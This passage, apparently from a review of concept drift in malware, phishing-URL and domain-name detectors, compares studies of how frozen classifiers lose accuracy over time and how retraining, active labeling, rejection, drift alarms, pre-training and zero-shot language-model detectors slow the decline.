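Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Moirae*, present a detector in which language models examine screenshots, screen changes and system calls from a running app. To show its advantage, they trained older detectors on AndroZoo apps from 2011–2016 and tested them on each year from 2017 to 2021. CL-Malware's accuracy fell from 92.46% to 61.50%, and DroidEvolver's F1 fell from 91.71% to 60.23%. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

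These baseline results call for caution because Zeng and colleagues had a reason to want the baselines to do badly. CL-Malware and DroidEvolver are designed to keep updating on new apps. If Zeng and colleagues ran them without updates, as their description of the training suggests, they disabled the feature meant to keep the classifiers from losing accuracy on newer apps.

The comparison with Moirae is also unsound. On the 2017–2021 apps, the accuracy, precision and recall of the older detectors imply that about half of the test apps were malware. Moirae's figures imply that about a quarter were, so it must have been tested on a different set of apps.

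Each baseline still declines despite both problems. CL-Malware's accuracy over all five years was 84.88%. If every year supplied the same number of apps, its accuracy averaged 90% in 2018–2020, and nearly the whole loss came in 2021. The collection has only 16,216 apps from eleven years, so a single bad year could also reflect a small or unusual sample.

### Windows programs and PDF files

Kan and colleagues also applied their rules to Windows programs and PDF files. On the EMBER collection, a decision-tree model trained on the first three months of 2017 had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months, compared with 0.61 for Drebin over 24 months of Android apps. On PDF files, the AUT was 0.97 over ten weeks. They attribute the difference to the slower development of Windows and the stable format of PDF files. Labelling may also contribute, since they counted a Windows file as malware only if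 40 or more products flagged it, compared with four for an Android app.

Canale found even less decline on Windows files. On SOREL, another Windows collection, a neural network that reads raw bytes kept its recall above 99.8% at an FPR of 0.1% for four months. On BODMAS, the decision-tree model from the earlier monthly test missed few files over the following months, but new families grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The model caught 70–96% of the files from new families and 97–99% of those from known ones. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap for domain names, where their model missed names from new families at nearly three times the rate of names from known ones. A detector can therefore look stable while most malware still comes from known families.

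### New features or changed old ones

A detector can become less accurate over time because apps contain features that did not exist before, or because existing features become more or less common. When a company retrains, the cause affects whether it should rebuild its feature list or only learn new weights for the old one.

In *Is It Overkill?* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues distinguished data-space drift from feature-space drift. In data-space drift, a detector's features stay the same but their distribution changes. In feature-space drift, new samples bring new features, so both the feature set and its distribution change. For example, if a ransomware detector counts disk writes, new ransomware that writes ten times as often causes data-space drift. Ransomware that starts to use an encryption library no earlier program contained causes feature-space drift.

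The team compared three detectors on about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021, a tenth of them malware. All three used Drebin's features and a small neural network.

| Detector | Features | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The 20,000 best from the first three months | Once, on those three months |
| Fixed features | The same 20,000 throughout | Every month, on the latest three months |
| Updated features | The 20,000 best from the latest three months | Every month, on the latest three months |

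The frozen detector's F1 fell over the years, as expected. Both retrained detectors kept a high F1, and their curves were nearly identical. In the later years, the detector with fixed features scored slightly higher, perhaps because some newly chosen features were useful only briefly. The result held with a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, and with two other types of model.

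The number of distinct features in the apps grew from about 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million by the end of 2021. Only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any app in the last three months. Surprisingly, these carried enough information for a retrained detector, and they were, on average, more important than the features that had disappeared.

The same experiment on EMBER gave the same result. The frozen model's F1 fell by 17% at the start of 2018, while the two retrained models did equally well. That held even with only text features such as the names of imported functions, which grew from 4.4 million to 20.7 million distinct strings.

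Chen and colleagues conclude that data-space drift is the main cause of the decline. This is right as they define the term, which also covers old features that disappear, because their frequency falls to zero. Their result therefore means that even if most old features disappear, the few that remain are enough, provided that the weights are up to date.

DroidEvolver can update itself using its own predictions as labels instead of true labels. Its F1 was 0.6–0.7 with predicted labels and over 0.8 with true labels. Updating the features helped when the labels were predicted but made almost no difference when they were true. Labels that are still wrong when a company retrains could also lower F1, although the experiment did not test late labels.

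It is unclear whether the result carries over to URLs. Many Android apps share permissions and system calls, whereas about 90% of the distinct words in a large URL sample occurred only once. In the earlier parcel scam example, a word-level model with a fixed 2022 vocabulary could be retrained every night and still have no weight for "parcel" or "redelivery". A character-level model should come closer to the Android result because its alphabet does not change.

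### Malware and web results side by side

The table compares the main malware results with the web results from the previous section. Each row shows how a frozen model performed on an early test and on a late one.

| Study | Period | Malicious items missed | FPR | Course of the decline | Benign items in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, domain names, Endgame | 2020 to 2025 | 5.0% → 7.5% | 3.8% → 12.0% | Misses rise gradually, FPR jumps in 2024 | Popularity lists, which shrank |
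| McGahagan, web pages, 99 features | Week 1 to week 11 | 11.2% → 37.0% | 0% throughout | Steady | The same sites every week |
| Fernando and Komninos, URLs, forest from 2016 | 2016 to 2024 | 13.7% → 43.1% | 10.8% → 19.3% | One drop, then level | A new repository for each year |
| King and colleagues, scam pages | Several months | Under 1% → 2.2% | Set at 1% | Slight | Not renewed |
| Kan and colleagues, Android, Drebin | 2015–2016 to 2017–2018 | 53% → 70% | 0.9% → 2.2% | Steps, with partial recoveries | New apps every month |
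| Haque and colleagues, Android, LAMDA | 2013–2014 to 2018–2025 | 1.7% → 64.1% | 2.7% → 1.3% | Drops in 2017 and 2024, recovery between | New apps every year |
| Haque and colleagues, Android, API Graph | 2013 to 2015–2018 | 22.4% → 45.0% | 0.33% → 0.61% | One drop, then level | New apps every year |
| Canale, Windows programs | November 2019 to September 2020 | 2.2% → 3.8% | 0.05% → 0.10%, with a peak of 0.62% | Slow, with brief jumps in FPR | New files every month |

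Misses grew in every row. False alarms grew in most of the tests that could have shown an increase, with LAMDA the exception, but the amount varies widely.

Android detectors lost recall faster than Windows and domain-name detectors. API Graph's miss rate rose by 25 percentage points within a year, while Endgame's rose by 2.5 points in five years. This is partly because the domain-name archive keeps listing the output of old algorithms, whereas Android malware families appear and disappear. The comparison with URLs is less clear, because the steepest URL decline reflects a change of source as well as the passage of time, and no URL test covers as long a period as LAMDA.

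Most of the declines happen in steps. This could be because performance depends mainly on which campaigns or families dominate a given period. A change of data source would also produce steps, and in several of these studies the data source and the dominant campaigns or families changed at the same time. McGahagan's steady decline is the exception, probably because the test followed the same pages as they changed one by one.

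### Why false alarms rise for domain names but not in LAMDA

LAMDA's false positive rate halved while Endgame's tripled. Haque and colleagues suggest that benign apps behave more consistently over the years. If so, the contrast would reflect a real difference between apps and domain names.

Kamol and colleagues' measurements do not fit this explanation well. They compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that benign apps had changed more than malware, above all in code structure. They used the same archive and labelling rule as LAMDA. Benign apps evidently changed, but not in ways that made detectors flag them.

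A low FPR can also mean that a detector is flagging fewer apps of both classes. Between the training years and 2018–2025, LightGBM's recall on LAMDA fell from 98% to 36% and its FPR fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. Its AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.780, so it also became much worse at telling malware from benign apps, which the FPR alone doesn't show. In the bell-curve model used earlier for AUC and recall, a detector with an AUC of 0.780 would have to flag more than 80% of benign apps to catch 98% of malware.

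False-alarm rates rose on other Android data, so they are not stable for Android apps in general. On API Graph, the FPR of all four detectors was roughly twice as high in 2015–2018 as in 2013. Drebin's FPR more than doubled in the extended *TESSERACT* test. Even within LAMDA, the neural network's FPR rose from 2.6% to 4.0% in 2016–2017 before falling to 1.1%.

The class ratio in the training data may explain some of the difference between these datasets. LAMDA aims for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, while the other two have about 10% malware. A higher share of malware in training makes a detector more likely to flag apps as malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the malware share in Drebin's training data from 10% to 50%, its false alarms rose from 965 to 3,728. A false alarm rate that starts at 2.7% can fall much further than one that starts at 0.33%.

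Researchers also choose the benign classes differently. LAMDA, McNdroid and *TESSERACT* count an app as benign only if no vendor on VirusTotal flags it, and discard apps with one to three detections. Kan and colleagues put the discarded group at about 9% of AndroZoo. These are the apps most likely to confuse a detector, so leaving them out lowers the FPR in every year. Lee and colleagues did not screen their popularity lists this way. They acknowledge that such lists contain a few malicious or parked domains, so some of Endgame's false alarms may have been correct.

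Much of the rise for domain names came from these lists, which raised the early scores by repeating names from the training data and later shrank. Android researchers remove exact copies and draw new apps each year, so repetition raises their early scores less, although updated versions of the same app may still appear in both the training and test data.

Most of the contrast therefore seems to come from how the teams collected benign items and the thresholds their detectors used. A smaller part may be real, since Endgame's FPR also rose slightly between 2024 and 2025, when the popularity lists stayed about the same size.

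## What slows the decline

Trying any remedy for a detector's ageing also tests the cause, much like the mixed split that Yao and colleagues used. If a detector updated on newer apps does well on a test that a copy without the update fails, the copy's training data were out of date.

The longest Android test points to drift, because retraining on newer data closed about four fifths of the gap between Drebin's cross-validation score and its later performance. Drebin's F1 was 0.85 in cross-validation. Over 2015–2018, its AUT was 0.50 when Kan and colleagues froze it and 0.79 when they retrained it every month. The retrained detector also had more data, but that is unlikely to be the main reason it did better. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen and colleagues retrained detectors on only the latest three months of apps, the same length of time their frozen detectors had trained on, and F1 stayed high.

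### Starting again or carrying on

A company can retrain from scratch on everything it has collected, or keep the old model and train it a little further on the newest data. Lee and colleagues compared the two on domain names. For periodic retraining, they trained a new model each year on all names since 2017 and tested it on the following year's names. For continued training, they took the 2017–2019 model, trained it for one pass over the next year's names, tested it on the year after that, and repeated this with the updated model.

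Continued training and retraining from scratch both raised F1 above that of the frozen models, and continued training generally did better. The study's own pre-trained model, DRIFT, had the highest F1 in every test year when its training was continued. Only its small two-layer classifier changed each year, while the large networks that turn a name into numbers stayed fixed. Building DRIFT took about 75 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and retraining from scratch repeats that work every year.

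F1 is a poor measure here, though, because about 91% of the collection's 2025 names were malicious. A program that flagged every name would score 0.954, and the frozen DRIFT scores about 0.961. The comparison's results appear only as F1 curves, so they don't show whether updating the model reduced the false alarms, which had tripled since 2020. Continued training may even have added some. About 92% of the 2024 names were malicious, so unless the team balanced the classes, a training pass over them would push the model towards flagging more names, which F1 rewards when most test names are malicious.

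Lee and colleagues describe the gains from yearly retraining as short-lived at best, but their evidence for 2024 and 2025 is weaker because the benign lists were shrinking.

### Learning from one address at a time

Continued training in its purest form is online learning, in which the model adjusts its weights after every labeled item. Justin Ma and colleagues applied it to suspicious URLs in 2009. For a logistic model, each word in the address gets the new weight

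w ← w + η × (y − p)

where y is the label, p is the probability the model gave, and η sets the size of the step.

The invented word-level model of 2022 gave `parcel-redelivery.shop/login` a probability of 0.38 because it had a weight only for "login". If the address turns out to be phishing and η is 0.5, the weight of each of its four words rises by 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31, including the three words that had no weight before. After this one label, the model would give another address with the same four words a probability of 0.68 and flag it.

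The same update also raises the score of the genuine shop at `garden-furniture.shop/login` to 0.53, because "shop" and "login" have both gained weight. The model flags the shop until a benign label corrects the weights, so online learning adapts only as fast as labels arrive. If vendors had at first labelled the parcel scam benign, the update would have lowered each word's weight by 0.19 instead.

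Kulaglic and Al-Tarawneh (2026), in *Adaptive Phishing Website Detection Using Incremental Machine Learning*, tested a range of incremental learning algorithms on a public phishing dataset. The best accuracy was 90.15%, and one lightweight model needed only 1.81 KB of memory. Accuracy in such tests is evidence of how well a model handles drift only if the items arrive in date order, with a realistic delay before each label, and many public phishing datasets have no dates.

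### Choosing what to label

Miller and colleagues retrained a detector for Windows files each week, combining vendors' verdicts, which are free but arrive late, with accurate labels from experts, who are in short supply. They accepted vendors' "malicious" verdicts unchanged and relabeled as malicious any undetected file that the current model scored above a high threshold. Of the remaining files, they sent those with the highest scores to a reviewer and added the rest to the training data as benign.

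The system picks files with high scores for review because every unreviewed file gets a benign label, so a review changes the training data only if it finds malware. The usual alternative, uncertainty sampling, picks the files closest to the decision boundary. With 80 reviews a day, its detection rate at an FPR of 0.1% was 17 percentage points lower than the full system's, though part of that gap comes from the system's other rules.

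At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detection rate was 72% with no reviews, 77% with ten reviews a day and 89% with 80. The collection averaged about 1,200 files a day, so ten reviews covered less than 1% of the files and 80 covered about 7%. A large vendor received over 300,000 files a day at the time. Miller and colleagues expect that more training data would require more reviews to get the full benefit.

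The experiment simulated reviewers by revealing each file's mature label. When the simulated reviewers instead recognised 90% of malware and mislabelled 5% of benign files as malicious, detection with 80 reviews fell from 89% to 82%, still well above the 72% without reviews.

The reviews here mostly made up for late labels, since the same detector reached 91% without reviewers when every training label was mature. Retraining more often than about every two weeks brought little gain.

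McFadden and colleagues measured how much labeling new apps helps when drift is the main problem. They trained detectors on the first year of each of two Android collections, one from 2014–2018 and one from 2021–2023. Each month after that, they labeled a fixed number of apps chosen by uncertainty sampling and retrained on them, a practice called active learning. Their own detector, DRMD, uses reinforcement learning, with larger rewards for malware and for newer apps. The table gives the AUT of F1 for DRMD and for the best of three ordinary classifiers, calculated from the published differences. All use Drebin's features.

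| Apps labeled per month | 2014–2018: DRMD | 2014–2018: best ordinary classifier | 2021–2023: DRMD | 2021–2023: best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Both collections average a little over 4,000 apps a month, so 50 labels cover about 1% of a month's apps. On the older apps, those 50 labels produced over half of the ordinary classifier's total gain. With 400 labels, its AUT was 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.79 that Kan and colleagues got by labeling every app in a collection of the same size from the same years. The best ordinary classifier may not have been Drebin's, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but labeling a tenth of the apps evidently worked about as well as labeling them all.

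Each setting had a single run, so differences of one or two hundredths mean little. The experiment also gave the retrained model correct labels every month, which real reviewers could not guarantee. Labels did not make up for a small feature set. With 379 features per app, 400 labels a month raised DRMD's AUT on the newer apps only from 0.44 to 0.51.

### Withholding doubtful verdicts

A detector can also abstain on files that look unlike its training data. Transcend, a 2017 framework, and its successor in *Transcending Transcend* do this with conformal evaluation, which measures how unusual a new item is for its class. The method needs a calibration set, which *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* takes from the last weeks before the test.

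Each calibration file gets a score for how badly it fits its class, for example one minus the probability that the detector gives that class. When the detector calls a new file malware, the file's p-value is the share of calibration malware that fits at least as badly. If only 8 of 1,000 calibration malware files fit that badly or worse, the p-value is 0.008. With a threshold of 0.05, the detector withholds its verdict and sends the file to an analyst.

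If new malware resembled the calibration malware, about 5% of it would fall below that threshold, but the share grows under drift. A rising rejection rate can therefore serve as a warning, but it also means analysts have the most samples to review when the detector is performing worst.

McFadden and colleagues tested a simpler kind of rejection, in which the detector withholds its least certain verdicts at the end of each month. Withholding 400 verdicts a month, about 9% of the apps, raised DRMD's AUT from 0.58 to 0.63 on the older apps and from 0.61 to 0.75 on the newer ones. Some improvement is almost automatic if, as is usual, the score covers only the apps that still get a verdict. Labeling 400 apps and retraining on them gave 0.73 and 0.77. Doing both gave 0.77 and 0.86, so when analysts look at doubtful apps anyway, their verdicts are worth using for training.

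A second version of DRMD learned when to abstain. With the list of 379 features, it withheld between 556 and 655 verdicts a month on the newer apps, roughly one in seven, and its AUT was still no higher than 0.54. Rejection withholds the most verdicts and helps least when the features are poor.

Delaying a decision is less useful for web filters. A malware analyst can leave a file in quarantine overnight, but a browser has to load or block a page within a fraction of a second.

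### Knowing when to retrain

Retraining on a fixed schedule wastes effort in months when the data changes little and comes too late when it changes quickly. An alarm that predicted a loss of accuracy would solve both problems, but it would have to work without labels, because labels arrive late.

Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, tested whether changes in a model's rules can warn of changes in its accuracy. For each two-month window of EMBER2024, they trained a small decision tree to tell one malware family from benign files and measured how much its rules had changed since the previous window. They then used rank correlation to check whether large rule changes went with changes in accuracy in the next window. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together, and 0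 would mean that they were unrelated.

Averaged over six families, the best measures had correlations of about 0.2 in absolute value. One measure's correlation was 0.8 for the family wacatac but −0.85 for cosmu, a difference the average conceals. With two-week windows, the best average correlation was 0.11.

These results are weak, but the test was unlikely to produce strong ones. EMBER2024 covers 64 weeks, so each correlation comes from a handful of windows, and with so few, values of 0.8 in either direction can arise by chance. Accuracy also stayed around 98% for four of the six families, which left almost no loss to predict.

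The correlations were higher, averaging 0.42, when the trees had to tell two malware families apart. In that setting, Kalný and colleagues also tried using the rejection rate of Transcend's successor as an alarm. Its correlation averaged 0.23 for one version and about zero for the other. The signals were weakest when the trees had to separate malware from benign files, which is the task a company filtering malware faces.

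*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more hopeful conclusion, though Jureček and Stamp worked on both studies. The team sorted Android malware from five families by date, split each family into batches of 50 files, and trained models to tell the families apart. They retrained the models when an unsupervised alarm went off. One version of the alarm clustered the files in neighbouring batches and went off when the clusters became noticeably tighter or looser.

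| Small neural network | Mean accuracy | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.825 | One |
| Retrained when the alarm went off | 0.948 | Over 58% fewer than with every batch |
| Retrained on every batch | 0.967 | One per batch |

Another alarm, which counts how many files in a new batch look like outliers, generally did even better. According to Kalný and colleagues, Mishra and Stamp had earlier used a clustering-based alarm to train about 40% fewer models while losing at most half a percentage point of accuracy.

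The gain over the frozen model is further evidence of drift, since newer files restored most of the accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the alarm works. The alarm triggered retraining on about four batches in ten. Retraining on every second or third batch without an alarm might have done equally well, but none of the three scenarios tests that.

The setup also favors good results. Each new model learned from 30 files of a batch and was scored on the other 20, so labels were available immediately and the test files came from almost the same time as the training files. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned their models on the test files. They acknowledge this and treat the results as an upper bound. They also chose the alarm's settings by test accuracy.

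The two studies can both be right, because an alarm that barely predicts the next loss can still trigger enough retraining to keep a model up to date. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization*, a plan published in November 2026 without results, proposes a comparison that would settle the value of such alarms. It would compare retraining after an alarm with retraining every four weeks, retraining after a measured drop in performance, and no retraining. It would also compare how many weeks each alarm takes to go off at the same rate of false alarms.

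Studies also differ on how much updating the features helps. Kalný and colleagues report that in *Fast & Furious*, updating the features along with the classifier raised F1 by 22% on one Android dataset and 9% on another, compared with retraining the classifier alone. Chen and colleagues found almost no benefit from updating the features when the labels were correct.

### Features meant to last

Retraining corrects the decline each time it appears but doesn't remove the cause. Lee and colleagues tried to slow the decline by teaching the model what domain names look like in general before teaching it which ones are malicious. They pre-train on unlabeled names from 2017–2019 with three tasks: filling in masked characters or word pieces, restoring the order of a shuffled name, and judging whether a name has been shuffled. One network works on characters and another on word pieces, and a classifier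 trained on labeled data combines them.

The pre-trained network missed 5.2% of generated names over 2020–2025, compared with 6.8% for the same network trained on labels alone. Precision did not change.

| Generated names missed | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame | 5.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| M-ResNet | 4.3% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| HMT | 6.9% | 8.7% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
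| DRIFT, pre-trained | 4.0% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 6.7% |

Until 2023, DRIFT declined more slowly than the others. Its miss rate rose by 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 for Endgame. Then 67 new families entered the archive in 2024, and DRIFT lost 1.9 points in one year while Endgame lost 0.6. Over the whole period, they declined almost equally, by 2.7 and 2.6 points. Pre-training produced a better detector throughout but did not protect it from a sudden change.

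It helped even less with ordinary names. DRIFT's false positive rate still rose from 3.3% to 9.7%, partly because the popularity lists shrank. Lee and colleagues call this an open problem.

The comparison of the three pre-training tasks supports testing over several years. A model pre-trained only to fill in masked pieces missed 3.8% of the generated names in 2020, the lowest rate of any version, but 8.2% in 2025, the highest. Choosing between the versions on a one-year test would therefore have meant picking the one that performed worst in 2025.

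### Language models that nobody trained on malware labels

A zero-shot model is a general language model that gets only instructions, so it has no malware labels that can go out of date. Zeng and colleagues built Moirae on this idea, arguing that malware's code changes quickly but its aims, such as extortion and text-message fraud, stay much the same. Moirae's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% in every year from 2017 to 2021, while CL-Malware's had fallen to 61.5% by 2021.

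Moirae and CL-Malware faced different mixes of malware and benign apps, so the AUC of a yes-or-no verdict is a fairer comparison than accuracy. Over the five years, that AUC is 0.87 for Moirae and 0.85 for CL-Malware. Moirae's lead is much smaller than its lead in accuracy, and most of it presumably comes from 2021. Moirae also weakened that year, when its recall fell to about 77%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to malicious behaviour that never appeared during a two-minute run in an emulator.

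Moirae's precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 8.7% over the five years, close to the 8.8% in Saul and colleagues' test of Gemini on sandbox reports. If 1% of apps were malicious, only about one in eleven of Moirae's alarms would be correct. In *PhreshPhish*, which tested web pages, the prompted language model also did worse than a text model further trained on phishing data.

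A stable score on old apps is also weak evidence that a language model resists drift. The language models in Moirae are years newer than the apps from 2017–2021, and their training text may well include security reports on the same malware families. For a trained detector, that would count as temporal snooping. A fair test would use only apps that appeared after the language model's training cut-off and track its scores month by month.

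Swapping the language model also changes the detector's behaviour. When different models gave the final verdict on the same evidence, recall on another Android dataset ranged from 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 93% with GLM-5.1. A company that relies on an outside supplier's model would have to recheck its error rates at every upgrade, as it would after retraining its own model.

Moirae is expensive to run. It used between about 100,000 and a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per app, and benign apps averaged 397,000 on one dataset and 673,000 on another. McFadden and colleagues cite an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day. Screening them all would take roughly 4 to 7 billion tokens a day and about 14 emulators running around the clock. An app store might be able to afford that, but a browser can't screen every URL this way because it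 has only about 10 milliseconds for each one. It could at most use a language model to recheck the few URLs that a faster classifier labels with low confidence.
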